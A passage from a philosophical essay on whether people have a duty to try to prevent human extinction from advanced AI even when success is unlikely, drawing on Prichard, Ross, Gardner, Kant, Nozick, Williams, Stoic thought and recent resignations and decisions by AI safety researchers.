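Extinction also differs from the problem Kant had in mind. He thought that moral progress would be interrupted but never end, so each generation could pass the task on to the next, which extinction would make impossible. On the other hand, Mendelssohn could point to all of recorded history for failed attempts at moral progress, and no one has a comparable record of failed attempts to survive superintelligent AI. Doubts about surviving it are therefore weaker evidence of futility than doubts based on past attempts would be.

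*Duty, nature, right* finds Kant's reply to Mendelssohn incomplete because he insists that each individual has a duty to contribute to progress but has no conclusive answer on how to act on it. He expected rather little progress to come from anyone's plans and most of it to come from nature, which would make wars so expensive that states would have to form a federation.

### An obligation to exert oneself

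The climber needs a rescue, and a failed attempt does nothing for her, so a defender of the duty has to explain why it should require only the attempt. The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard gave an explanation in a 1932 lecture, "Duty and Ignorance of Fact" (in Prichard (2002), *Moral Writings*). He had earlier included the result in the duty, in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912). On that view, a man who asks whether he ought to pay his bills is asking whether he ought to cause the tradesmen to have what he promised them.

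W. D. Ross, another Oxford philosopher, goes through the lecture in *The General Nature of What Is Right*, a chapter of his *Foundations of Ethics*, and says that it changed his mind. The lecture compares the objective view, that the facts of the situation make an act someone's duty, with the subjective view, that the person's beliefs about those facts do.

Prichard's example is a driver coming out of a side road. If she slows down and finds the main road empty, hardly anyone would think she had been mistaken about her duty to slow down. The objective view implies that she was, because it says she has that duty only if there is traffic. Prichard says the objective view conflicts with every case in which we think we ought to do something as insurance for someone else. Work on existential risk is largely insurance of this kind. If advanced AI turns out to be harmless, that won't show that the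 people who took precautions had no duty to take them.

The objective view also makes it impossible to know that one has a duty. A bystander who sees a man collapse may think that the man has fainted and that shouting would revive him, but the bystander can't be sure of either. On the subjective view, his duty depends on what he thinks likely, and he can nearly always tell what that is. Prichard admits that in borderline cases the bystander can't tell whether he thinks it likely enough that shouting will help. Deciding when a search has become hopeless involves the same difficulty, and the subjective view doesn't remove it.

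Prichard then questions whether a duty is ever a duty to bring something about. Someone about to thread a needle can't know that he will succeed. He can't even know that he will move his hand, because he may have become paralysed since he last moved it. If he has, he will do exactly what he did when the hand last moved, and only the result will differ. So Prichard concludes that an obligation is always an obligation to set oneself to do something. Ross calls this a "self-exertion" and concludes that nobody can have a claim to have his life saved by someone else, but at most a claim that the other person exert himself to save it.

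Ross previously thought that a man who promised to return a book did his duty only if the book arrived. On that view, a man who posted it carelessly did his duty if the post office happened to deliver it, and a man who packed it well failed in his duty if it got lost, although he had acted more conscientiously. Ross now thinks the careful man did his duty even if the book got lost, because he took the steps that were reasonable for someone who wanted to return it.

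He also says that a person should keep considering the facts until she has to act, or until more thought would not improve her judgement, and then do what seems most likely to produce the right result. This gives a partial answer about Coxon. If he had taken Soares's advice after thinking as carefully as two days allowed, he would have done his duty, even though Soares later decided the advice was wrong.

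Ross goes further and says that someone who is mistaken about morality itself should still do what he honestly thinks right. Suppose an engineer founds an AI company because he sincerely believes he must build the technology before less careful people do, and the company speeds up the race. On Ross's account, he did his duty. But Ross also says that conscience without insight or foresight has often led to deplorable acts, and that a person who acted on mistaken beliefs should be rather ashamed.

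Prichard's example of the paralysed hand shows that the same effort can have different results, but not that people can owe each other only efforts. A borrower who does everything he can to find the money and fails still owes it. Effort isn't entirely under a person's control either, since a stroke that paralyses a hand can also make someone forget what he was trying to do.

*Excuses and ‘“Ought” Implies “Can”’* (1975) objects that Prichard confuses having an excuse with having no duty. A man who says he would have helped his parents if he had known they were in need is asking people not to blame him. If he had never had a duty to help them, he would have nothing to excuse. On this view, ignorance can remove the blame for failing without removing the duty.

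### Unlikely to succeed and unable to succeed

Philosophers often say that "ought" implies "can", meaning that a person ought to do something only if he can do it. Even if this is true, it doesn't follow from humanity being almost certainly doomed that nobody ought to save it, because "almost certainly won't" is a different claim from "can't". The political philosopher David Estlund gives the example of a professor who could easily dance like a chicken in front of his class but almost certainly won't.

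The probability that people achieve something is the probability that they try, multiplied by the probability that they succeed if they try. Suppose there is only a 5% chance that the major governments will seriously try to agree on an AI treaty, but a 60% chance that they would succeed if they did. The chance of a treaty is then 3%. A researcher who is certain to try to solve a technical problem, and has a 3% chance of solving it, is equally likely to succeed. But the researcher's chance is low because the problem is hard, while the governments' chance is low mainly because they are unwilling to try. The governments can't use their own unwillingness to show that they have no duty to try.

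Unlike the ministers, a campaigner can't decide what they will do, so their unwillingness is an external obstacle for her. The 5% doesn't excuse the ministers, but it may be a good reason for her to work on something else.

Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith, in their 2012 article "Political Feasibility", distinguish two kinds of obstacle. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, make an outcome impossible. Soft constraints, such as institutions and culture, only make success less likely for those who try, and people can change them over time. An aim that is unachievable today may be achievable in ten years if someone starts removing the obstacles now, and Gilabert thinks people can have a duty to do this. A campaigner who can't get a treaty signed could still train the inspectors it would need. Such work helps only if there is enough time, and many of the people most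 worried about AI think there isn't.

A person can also be able to do something in one sense but not in another. A woman in front of a locked safe with a six-digit code can press any six keys, including the six that would open it. But she doesn't know the code, and her chance with one guess is one in a million. It would be odd to say that she ought to open the safe. If a child were locked inside, she clearly ought to try, though the best attempt would probably be to look for the owner. Researchers who don't know how to make a superintelligent AI safe are in a similar position. There may well be a series of steps that would make it safe, and a duty to try would require them to look for those steps, or for a way to stop anyone building the system before they find them.

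### When only many people together can succeed

A person may have a duty to help produce a treaty even though nobody can produce one alone. Suppose a tree has fallen on a walker, and lifting it would take all four strangers standing nearby. If each stranger were excused from helping because he couldn't lift the tree alone, all four could leave the walker to die and none of them would have done anything wrong.

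The better view is that the four have a duty to lift the tree together, and that each has a duty to do his part to make that possible. He should say that he is willing, call the others over and take hold when they do. If the other three walk away, he need not try to lift it alone, but he should go for help. If each of the others is 90% likely to respond to a shout, there is a 73% chance that all three will. If each is only 20% likely to respond, the chance is under 1%. Shouting takes almost no effort in either case, so he should usually try it before giving up on them.

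The strangers can see how many of them there are, but a campaigner for an AI treaty has to consider that her work may make no difference. Chignell imagines a shopper, Oppy, who buys factory-farmed meat on the principle that a bad situation gives someone a reason to act only if the act has a non-negligible chance of improving it. If the campaigner accepts this principle, her duty depends on the same calculations about thresholds and averages as the expected value of her work.

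Chignell lists several reasons for a boycott that don't depend on making a difference. Someone may want to avoid complicity, or to stand with people who are doing right. She may also think it wrong to be one of the joint causes of a harm, even if the harm would have happened without her. These are good reasons for an engineer to refuse to build a dangerous system, even if the company replaces him the next day. They give less support to a duty to fix the problem, because an engineer can stop contributing to the danger by resigning, without attempting to reduce it.

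### Expertise, office and having helped cause the problem

When many people could help, some may have a stronger duty than others. A doctor on a plane has more reason than the other passengers to help a man who collapses, mainly because she is more likely to succeed. Expertise therefore strengthens the second premise. It can also give someone information that few others have. A researcher who has seen a company's safety tests fail may be one of the few people able to warn the public, and giving that warning takes much less time and effort than devoting a career to the problem.

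Taking a job can create a duty to act. A lifeguard has to go into the water even if a better swimmer is nearby, because he accepted the job and other people have stopped watching the sea. Having a lifeguard also settles who goes first, which a crowd of equally capable strangers might not do in time. The head of safety at an AI company has a similar duty if the public and her own colleagues rely on her to raise the alarm.

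Ross counts making reparation for an injury as a special obligation, like keeping a promise. A hiker who carelessly kicked the stone that hit a climber has a stronger duty to help than a hiker who only saw it fall. By this reasoning, the people who built dangerous AI systems owe more than those who only read about them. The duty of someone who contributed by accident is less clear. If Altman is right that Yudkowsky's warnings helped start OpenAI, they had the opposite of the effect he intended, and many people would say he owes no more than anyone else.

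Nobody can work out from these facts what would help. A founder who feels responsible for the AI race may be badly placed to end it, because he owns shares in one of the competitors and has spent years believing his company was the solution.

The philosopher Hans Jonas based responsibility on power. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he argued that older moral theories could concentrate on neighbours and the near future because human action seldom reached further. Modern technology can end human life, so the people who control it must act in ways compatible with genuine human life continuing on Earth. His model is the newborn baby, who can't offer anything in return or assert any rights, but whose helplessness obliges those who can care for it to do so. Later generations depend on people alive today in the same way.

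But later generations, unlike the baby, don't exist yet. If humanity dies out, they never will, so it is unclear whose need the duty answers. Jonas accepts that people who don't exist have no rights, so he relies instead on a prior duty to ensure that human beings exist at all. He bases this duty on the idea that nature itself contains purposes and that these have value. Someone who fears extinction within ten years can share his conclusion without believing this, because billions of people now alive, including babies, would die.

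Jonas also held that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole, and that when forecasts conflict, the bad ones should get more weight. This is fairly clear advice for a company deciding whether to train a system that might kill everyone. It is less useful to an organizer whose campaign might slow the AI race or intensify it, because there are bad forecasts both for acting and for doing nothing.

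### Trying in order to succeed

Ross thinks that a person owes only the attempt. Gardner starts instead from the result, pointing out that people usually have a reason to try to do something because they have a reason to do it. On his mother's birthday, he has reason to telephone her because she is expecting a call. If he rings her by accident while calling someone else, he has done what she was expecting without trying to. If the line is busy, he has reason to try again. If he learns that she is camping in the mountains and can't be reached, he has no reason to keep dialling.

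Gardner's main example is a man who can't swim, watching someone drown from a remote clifftop with no boat or telephone. The man has a reason to save the swimmer, which is why he is horrified that he can't. But he has no reason to try, because jumping in would only kill him too. Gardner concludes that impossibility removes the reason to try but not the reason to succeed, and that people who say "ought" implies "can" get this wrong.

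This is a serious objection to a duty that is meant to hold whatever the results. If trying matters because succeeding does, a failed attempt leaves the most important thing undone. Gardner imagines that he has invited friends to dinner on Christmas Day, has no food in the house and finds every shop closed. He has no duty to go shopping, or even to try, because trying can't produce a dinner. He should take his guests to a restaurant. If that is impossible too, he will break his duty to give them dinner even if he tried, because he invited them for a meal.

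Gardner also rejects an argument he finds in Kant for the view that duties cover only trying. Its premises are that only a good will gives an action unconditional value, that a good will affects only what we try to do, and that doing one's duty has unconditional value. It concludes that nobody can have a duty to succeed. Gardner replies that the argument uses "unconditional" in two senses. A duty is unconditional because it applies whatever the person wants, while the value of a good will is supposed to be independent of everything else as well, including results. The duty to feed one's guests is unconditional only in the first sense, since it applies even to a host who no longer wants company, but he fulfils it only if the guests get fed.

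He doesn't claim that people who fail are bad. The man on the cliff doesn't lack courage or kindness. Much of the disagreement between Ross and Gardner is therefore about whether a careful failure counts as leaving a duty undone or only as bad luck. The table compares their views on the missing climber, assuming she is alive.

| What happens | Ross | Gardner |
|---|---|---|
| The team searches carefully and finds her | Duty done | The team does what it had reason to do |
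| The team searches carelessly and finds her by luck | Duty not done | The reason to save her is satisfied anyway |
| The team searches carefully, but she was out of reach all along | Duty done | Its reason to save her gave it no reason to try, though it could not know that |
| The team knows that it can't reach her | No duty to search | A reason to save her, but no reason to try |

Gardner's view is least plausible in the third row. He says that a reason to succeed is also a reason to try only if trying will in the end succeed. By this standard, if humanity is going to die whatever anyone does, nobody working to prevent it has that kind of reason to try, however good their evidence looks. Gardner would say that anyone who thinks they do is mistaken. Prichard's driver is a good reply. She had a reason to slow down because she couldn't see that the main road was empty.

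The two accounts can be combined. A person has a reason to try when her evidence gives her some prospect of success, and she has that reason because succeeding matters. This keeps Gardner's explanation of why people try without making the reason depend on a fact that nobody can find out.

### How far the duty depends on results

On the combined account, a duty to try doesn't depend on the outcome. People who make a careful effort to save humanity have done what the duty requires, even if humanity dies anyway or would have survived without them.

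The duty also doesn't have to weaken in proportion to the chance of success. Gardner allows that people can have reasons to try that don't come from reasons to succeed. A man might attempt a rescue partly to express his love for the person in danger, and this can make it rational to try harder than the chance of success alone would justify. The rescuers may likewise feel that they owe a search to a fellow climber, or to her family. That is why they may reasonably go out on a fourth morning even if they could expect to save more lives by doing something else.

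But Gardner adds that such reasons can't make an attempt rational once a person knows that nothing she does will contribute to success. Trying means acting because one thinks the action may help. If an asteroid is about to hit the Earth and an engineer fires a rocket that he knows will miss, he isn't trying to deflect the asteroid. He may be protesting or keeping his colleagues company, which may be good things to do, but a duty to attempt a fix doesn't require them.

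Yudkowsky said he was not sad that his institute had tried, because nobody could be sure beforehand that the problem was too hard. This is close to Kant's argument and is a good reason for having started, but it would not be a reason to continue if he became sure the problem was too hard. The duty can still apply to him as long as he thinks there is a small but real chance of success and that his work improves it, even if he doesn't know whether that chance is 1% or 5%.

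A campaigner needs some grounds for thinking that her work improves the chance of averting the danger. If she loses those grounds, she no longer has a duty to continue the campaign, however large the danger is. If the danger is real and she is still able to look, her duty is to find out whether something else would help.

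## What a duty to try leaves undecided

Two people can try equally hard to work out what would help and then do opposite things. In September 2026, researchers who all thought AI might kill everyone disagreed about whether to keep working at Anthropic.

### Resigning and staying

Coxon had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In the resignation posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he said Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. He thought such a gamble should require extraordinary confidence that there was no better course, and that a private company should not be the one to take it. He also thought a better course existed, since the attack on Hugging Face had made it more realistic for American AI companies to agree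 to slow down. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared the pressure to race would lead to shortcuts. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares.

Hubinger agreed about the danger but stayed at Anthropic. He wrote that the company was "trying its best", although it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Marks also stayed. He said he does safety research there because he hopes it will make an outcome as bad as extinction less likely. He had signed an open letter in favour of slowing down, so he and Coxon wanted much the same policy.

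Ten months earlier, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had made a fuller case for working inside the company in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He was leaving a charitable funder to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's AI, Claude, should behave. He put the probability that this kind of technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought Anthropic itself might play an important part in that. But a leading AI company can study the most capable models, publish evidence of danger and set an example for the industry, and he expected Anthropic to do more of this than its rivals. He thought the company was probably good for the world on balance, but that he could be wrong about that and still be right to join if his own work there did good.

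Joe Benton drew a different conclusion from similar fears and left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many safety researchers feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. He doubts that restraint will get political support while outsiders cannot see what the companies are doing, so he went to work on independent checks.

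Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, left partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that believing in Anthropic's good intentions can be dangerous. If staff think their company is more responsible than its rivals, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. Anthropic argues that slowing down could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up" (quoted in Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*).

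A duty to try could support any of these decisions, because each person had some grounds for thinking his choice would help. It rules out staying only for the shares, or resigning only to stop thinking about the problem. But deciding between Coxon's choice and Marks's also requires a forecast of what each would do.

Coxon and Marks may both have been right, because they had different jobs. Coxon's work made models more capable, so his departure may have slowed the race a little, unless somebody equally good replaced him. If Marks left, Anthropic would lose safety research.

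The answer can also change for one person in one job. Suppose a safety researcher compares staying with leaving for unrelated work. She thinks the research she would do and her replacement wouldn't lowers the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points. Her work also helps the company compete, which raises the risk by 0.001 points, so staying lowers it by 0.002 points. If she could lower it by 0.001 points by campaigning from outside, she should stay. But if her replacement would have done most of the same research, her contribution might be only 0.001 points. Staying would then leave the risk unchanged, and she should leave and campaign.

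Nobody can measure these numbers, but she can look for evidence, such as who else applied for her job and whether the company has ever delayed a product because of something her team found. Carlsmith says he would treat losing the freedom to write publicly as a strong reason to leave, and that he is wary of plans that depend on Anthropic doing the right thing at great commercial cost. He also admits that the shares he expects to receive could bias his judgement. Coxon gave up that incentive, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

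### A demand with no obvious limit

A person who has chosen how to help still has to decide how much of her life to devote to helping. If 100 mathematicians together achieved the reduction in risk that Gowers supposed, each would save 83,000 lives in expectation. Over a career of 80,000 hours, that is about one life an hour, so taking an evening off would mean saving about four fewer. A duty to try does not depend on this calculation, but it always seems possible to try more seriously.

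Philosophers of risk call a version of this problem the black hole challenge. It begins with a knowledge gap, where someone must decide without all the relevant facts and choose how long to keep looking for them. A drug regulator can fix in advance how much evidence it needs, because at some point patients need a decision more than another trial. But if the missing fact is whether something will destroy humanity, no other need seems important enough to end the search. The danger then absorbs all available time and money, including what people would have spent on clean drinking water, fighting antibiotic resistance, or other existential risks. Everything goes to whichever existential risk they happened to think of first.

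*The Tyranny of Existential Risk* (2024), a blog post, looks for ways to escape such a demand and finds an objection to each. One is self-care, since a person who never rests will work badly. The post argues that this excuse weakens as the expected disaster gets closer, and that it is bleak to value friendship only because it makes people more productive. Another is that aliens may already have occupied most of the universe, which would leave humanity a much smaller future to lose. But even if the probability of that is 99.999%, a hundred-thousandth of the original expected value remains, which is a trillion future lives if the original value was 10¹⁷.

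One proposed answer to the black hole challenge is to look for an option that is good enough. Suppose a new crop would need less pesticide but might damage the surrounding ecosystem. Its developers could plant it now, study it for up to eight years, or abandon it. If four years of study would be good enough, planting it sooner is irresponsible, and studying it longer is hard to justify because farmers will keep spraying in the meantime. Similarly, a researcher might decide that an ordinary working week is a good enough contribution to preventing extinction.

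It is hard to say what makes an option good enough. If the answer depends on weighing the things at stake in each case, a nearly infinite stake will outweigh everything else. An absolute standard would avoid this. For example, people who already live for 300 years could reasonably demand extensive testing before accepting a risky treatment that might extend their lives to 400, because what they have is already more than good enough. But nobody has worked out such a standard for existential risk. Without one, a researcher who accepts the proposal knows that there is a limit, but not whether she has reached it.

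The other proposal is that people should choose end points and conditions for stopping before they start. People tend to hesitate to begin an ambitious project if they cannot see where it ends, and once they have begun, they tend to keep finding reasons to continue. The researcher might give the problem 40 hours a week for three years and then decide again. The figures can be somewhat arbitrary, because their purpose is to get a sensible amount of work done.

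This proposal is more useful because she can apply it without first solving a problem in moral theory. But its reason for limits is outcome-based, that people do less good without them, and it gives an exceptionally tireless person no reason to stop. It also relies on everyday experience of how people behave, not on experiments. A date fixed in advance might fall a month before an important result, so she should use it to review the project rather than end it automatically.

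### How much latitude the duty leaves

Kant's ethics limits what duty demands, and the limit does not depend on productivity. *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) distinguishes perfect duties, which require or forbid particular acts, from imperfect duties, which require a person to adopt an end. Paying a debt is a perfect duty, while helping others is an imperfect one, so everyone must adopt other people's happiness as an end but has some latitude about whom to help, how, and how much.

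Kant said that latitude allows one duty to limit another, as when care for one's parents limits what one does for strangers, but he did not mean that she could drop the end whenever it was inconvenient. He also said that people need not sacrifice their true needs, which they have to judge for themselves. He thought a rule of giving up one's own happiness for others would conflict with itself if everybody followed it.

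If the duty to try is imperfect, a campaigner can spend Sunday with her daughter without having to show that it will improve her work on Monday. She can also work on engineered pandemics instead of AI. But if she could help and never does anything about any existential risk, she has not adopted the goal the duty requires.

This latitude is easier to defend for charity than for rescue. A man who walks past a drowning child cannot excuse himself by saying that he helps people on other days. Work on existential risk resembles both. It is an emergency if extinction may come within ten years, but for most people no single hour is decisive and many others could also help. The head of safety at an AI company has much less latitude on the day her tests fail. Even rescue teams send searchers home to sleep, though, and a duty that can reasonably take one whole night would crowd out every other duty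 if it took every night for 30 years. Kant's view gives a better reason for having a limit than either answer to the black hole challenge, but it does not settle how many hours are enough.

### What the duty does not permit

The stakes may seem to demand harming others, as well as spending time and money. *The Tyranny of Existential Risk* points out that someone who puts preventing extinction above everything else might have to torture a huge number of kittens to reduce the risk by a tiny fraction of a percent. The same reasoning applies to killing people. If saboteurs expected to kill ten people, the expected number of lives saved would exceed the deaths if the sabotage cut the risk of extinction by more than about one part in 830 million. They could not tell from any available evidence whether the true effect was above or below that figure.

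The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the term "side constraint" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) for a limit on what people may do in pursuit of any goal. For example, someone whose goal is to have as few murders as possible could have reason to commit one murder to prevent two, which a side constraint against murder would forbid.

Such constraints matter most when everything seems to be at stake. In ordinary life, fraud or violence seldom looks worthwhile, even to someone who judges acts only by their consequences. When eight billion lives are at stake, a small error in a guess can make almost anything look worthwhile, and many people are making such guesses. Suppose 1,000 people consider a scheme that would do harm, and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that it is justified and going ahead. The chance that at least one does so is over 99.99%. Yudkowsky also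 warns that desperate plans usually fail, which is another reason to forbid them in advance.

These are outcome-based reasons for a constraint. The duty-based reason is that the ten people have a claim not to be killed for somebody else's purpose, even a good one. The sabotage is wrong on both grounds. The two kinds of reason may support different conclusions if someone knows that a single killing would save everyone and that nothing else would. Nozick left open whether constraints hold in a catastrophe, and many philosophers who accept constraints think they can be overridden when the stakes are high enough. But an exception for someone who knows that a killing will prevent extinction does not cover someone who only hopes it will make extinction slightly less likely.

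It is harder to say whether working at an AI company breaks a constraint. Coxon's complaint that the companies are "gambling with our lives" is partly about the size of the risk and partly about imposing it on people who never agreed to it. Carlsmith likewise thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He separates whether working at a harmful organization does good from whether it is permissible. His intuition is that it is both for at least some safety researchers, but he does not try to settle the matter in detail.

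A constraint against imposing risk on others cannot forbid every risk, since every driver slightly endangers pedestrians. What it forbids has to depend on how large the risk is, how much of it a person's own work adds, and whether the people exposed have any say. By these criteria, someone who makes models more capable needs a stronger justification than someone who looks for their faults. The difference is smaller if reassuring test results lead the company to release a dangerous model sooner.

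### The charge of keeping one's hands clean

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described an unemployed chemist, George, who has a family to support. An older colleague can get him a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research more eagerly. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on well-being, would tell him to accept. Williams thought this answer overlooks each person's special responsibility for what he himself does. George's problem is nearly the one that Benton says his former colleagues face.

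George's critics could say that he is keeping his hands clean while other people suffer the consequences. Williams answered this charge of self-indulgence in his essay "Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence" (1976) by distinguishing between motives. The charge is fair only if George refuses mainly because he wants to go on seeing himself as a man who would never make weapons, since concern for his own virtue has then replaced concern for the people the weapons will poison. If he refuses because of what will happen to those people, the charge is unfair. Nobody can tell from the refusal alone which motive he has.

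This defends George's character better than it defends his decision. The enthusiastic chemist still gets the job, and George's good motives don't help the victims. Anyone who thinks George should refuse has to accept that refusing to do wrong oneself can leave the world worse off.

People who stay can be self-indulgent too. A safety researcher may enjoy being the only responsible person on her team, and it is flattering to believe that nobody outside one's own company will act responsibly. If she tries to find out whether she is wrong about her replacement, that suggests she cares more about the danger than about her self-image. Someone who has resigned can ask whether his warning changed anything. The charge of self-indulgence does not fit Coxon's stated reasons well, since they included the prospect of an agreement to slow down. It might fit an engineer who resigns quietly and never thinks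 about the subject again.

### Caring instead of obligation

Soares thinks people work better without feeling obliged to. He wrote *Replacing Guilt*, a series of essays first published on his blog, to help readers get rid of guilt as a motive entirely. He wants them to feel that they are still worthwhile human beings if they stop working before they collapse.

He objects to guilt mainly because it works badly. The threat of guilt is useful because it can stop someone from doing what she would regret. If she feels guilty every week, the threat isn't working, and she suffers for nothing. Someone who compares what she has done with all the suffering in the world will feel guilty every week, since she could always have done more. Obligation causes similar trouble. If someone works only because she "should", the work feels forced on her, and she is tempted to escape into a long evening of television,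 after which she feels worse.

Soares wants people to act because they care about something beyond themselves. Some would object that this is impossible because all anyone really wants is to feel good. He answers with the example of a robot that always chooses the act it predicts will get it the most stamps. The robot's only record of its stamps is a counter in its memory, but it would turn down a chance to raise the count without getting any stamps, so it wants the stamps and not a high count. In the same way, a person can want other people to survive, and not just want to believe that they will.

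Soares writes that "we will be measured only by what actually happens". This is harsher in one respect than Ross's view that a careful attempt is enough. It is also gentler, because Soares thinks that guilt about a failure has no further use once a person has learned what she can from it, and that she should then choose whichever of her current options seems most likely to lead to a good future.

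Soares presents this as what works "for me, at least", and research on burnout is a better guide to whether it works for others. Even if it does, knowing what motivates people well does not settle what they owe. A father who cooks dinner because he loves his children still owes them dinner on an evening when he feels nothing. A government minister who doesn't care about extinction will find no reason to act in Soares's advice, but a duty to try would still apply to him. Believing that one has a duty also doesn't require feeling guilty about it. The campaigner can therefore rely on caring for most of her motivation and still recognize a duty on the days when she doesn't care very much.

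Someone who works because she cares about eight billion people could still drive herself as hard as someone who works out of guilt. Soares answers that working until one drops is psychologically impossible, so people should do what they can within their limits. This resembles the practical answer to the black hole challenge. But most people also care about their friends, and if caring justifies working, it also justifies having dinner with them.

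### The forecasts that duty still needs

Someone who acts from duty therefore still has to predict results. She needs to know whether resigning or staying is more likely to help, since either could be a serious attempt. To divide her time between this duty and her other duties, she needs some idea of what another hour of work would add. Even to follow a constraint against endangering people, she has to estimate how much danger her work creates.

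These forecasts can be much narrower than an estimate of humanity's chance of survival. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% and Yudkowsky's near-certainty differ widely, but a researcher choosing between two jobs may not have to decide which is right. She has to judge which job would reduce the danger more, and she can sometimes tell by finding out who would replace her and whether anyone at the company acts on her team's reports.

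## Trying without expecting to succeed

A researcher may have picked the better of two jobs and still expect her project to fail and humanity to die out. A critic could say that she isn't really trying to make AI safe, because nobody sincerely sets out to do something they expect to fail at. If the critic is right, pessimists cannot fulfil a duty to try, however hard they work.

### Ten carbon copies

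The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a man pressing hard on his pen to make ten legible carbon copies. He can't tell whether the writing is reaching the bottom sheet, and he isn't confident that it is. But if it is, he is making ten copies intentionally, because that is why he is pressing hard. So a person can do something intentionally without believing that he is doing it.

Davidson also mentions a man who writes a will to provide for his children. He may doubt until he dies that it will help them, and he will never find out whether it did, but he can still intend to help them.

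Other philosophers think that intending to do something includes believing that one will do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on intention describes their evidence. Paul Grice observed that it sounds odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not." People also usually announce an intention by saying "I am going to", which sounds like a prediction. On this view, the pessimistic researcher can hope to make AI safe but can't intend to.

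In Grice's example, a man says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then admits that he may be in prison by that evening. Grice thinks the man should have said that he hoped to go, or that he would go if he was free. Davidson replies that the man's first remark was misleading but true. Adding conditions would not make it more accurate, because the list of things that might stop him is endless.

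Davidson's best argument is that reasons for intending differ from reasons for believing. A sailor who sees a squall coming has a reason to shorten sail, since the boat may otherwise capsize. But the danger of capsizing is not evidence that he will succeed in shortening sail. In the same way, the danger from AI gives the researcher a reason to work on safety but no reason to predict that she will succeed.

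Gilbert Harman and David Velleman, who both connect intention with belief, can answer that the man with the carbon paper intends only to try. But if he intends only to try and the tenth copy turns out blank, he has still done everything he intended, and it is hard to see why he should be disappointed or reach for a fresh sheet. The answer also doesn't remove the doubt, because a forgetful man can intend to post his bills on the way to work without being sure that he will even try.

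Davidson accepts a weaker requirement, that people cannot intend what they believe to be impossible. This excludes the engineer who believes her rocket is certain to miss the asteroid, but it allows an attempt that she believes has a 3% chance of success.

Doubt about success restricts what else a person can plan. Michael Bratman treats intentions as plans that guide people's other plans, so he thinks they should fit together and fit what people believe. He notes that someone can reasonably attempt two things while knowing that they can't both succeed. For instance, a researcher can work hard on applications for two full-time jobs in different cities, but she shouldn't sign a lease in both. A campaigner who gives a treaty a 3% chance can work for it as hard as anyone, but she shouldn't tell a colleague to drop his research because the treaty will make it unnecessary.

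### Aiming at what one controls

If success is unlikely, a person might choose a goal that is easier to reach, such as the Stoic goal of doing one's best. In Cicero's *De Finibus*, the speaker who defends Stoicism compares a good life to shooting at a target. The archer's ultimate aim is to do all he can to shoot straight, while hitting the target is "to be selected but not sought" (translation quoted in Burton 2022, *The Metaphor of the Stoic Archer, Explained*). He can string his bow well, check his arrows and allow for the wind, and still miss.

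In *Stoicism and the Art of Archery*, Sellars connects the archery comparison with the Stoic Antipater. He adds that some ancient writers likened the Stoic art of living to navigation and medicine, which they called "stochastic" arts because the outcome depends partly on things the practitioner doesn't control. For example, a patient may die even if the doctor treats him perfectly.

The Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture, gives similar advice to Arjuna, a warrior who doesn't want to fight a battle against his own relatives. The god Krishna tells him that he has a right to act but no right to the fruits of his action, and that he should not make those fruits his motive. In the same verse, Krishna warns him against becoming attached to inaction, so he can't use detachment as an excuse not to fight. In the next verse, Krishna tells him to keep an even mind in success and failure.

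A campaigner who adopted this kind of goal could achieve it every day, whatever happened to the treaty. But if hitting the target doesn't matter, it's unclear why the archer should aim well, and without a target he can't tell good aim from bad.

Ancient critics raised this objection against the Stoics, who called health and wealth "indifferent" but still told people to pursue them. Plutarch asked what was rational about selecting things that are neither useful nor valuable. Klein's *Making Sense of Stoic Indifferents* presents the objection as a dilemma. If health contributes to happiness, the Stoics are wrong that virtue is the only good. If health is worth pursuing apart from happiness, people have a second goal in life, which the Stoics also denied.

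Klein's solution is to treat health as evidence about what to do. The Stoics believed that nature follows a rational plan and that pursuing health is usually part of it. So if an act would protect someone's health, that is a reason to believe it is the right act, even though being healthy adds nothing to his happiness. If the same is true of the archer, the target is his evidence of where he ought to shoot, but hitting it does him no further good.

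This may resolve the contradiction in the Stoic view, but only for people who believe in nature's plan. A campaigner who wants to prevent eight billion deaths cares about the deaths themselves, not merely as evidence about how she should act. The Gita also relies on beliefs she may not share. Krishna has already told Arjuna what to do, and acting without attachment brings him closer to spiritual liberation even if he loses the battle. The campaigner has no such instructions, so she has to choose between organizing and resigning by asking what each would achieve.

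She can still use part of the Stoic advice if she cares whether people survive but judges her own work by whether she did the right thing given her evidence. Antipater's formula, in the notes for the University of Vermont's *CLAS 196/PHIL196*, is compatible with this. Under it, people should do everything that is up to them "in order to acquire" the things nature promotes, so the result remains part of the aim.

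Caring about the outcome and caring only about doing the work well can lead to different choices when circumstances change. If the target moves, an archer who wants to hit it will turn, while one who cares only about his form can keep shooting at the old spot. Similarly, a researcher whose company switches to a new kind of AI may find that her work no longer applies to it. She will look for another project if she cares about humanity's survival, but she can finish the old one with a clear conscience if she cares only about doing careful research.

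This version offers less peace of mind than the Stoic original. It can keep her from blaming herself for a failure she couldn't have prevented, but she will still be afraid that people will die.

### What hope adds to a possibility

A person can hope for a result even if she doubts it will happen. On the traditional philosophical account, she hopes for it if she wants it and believes it is possible but not certain. She doesn't have to estimate the odds more precisely than that.

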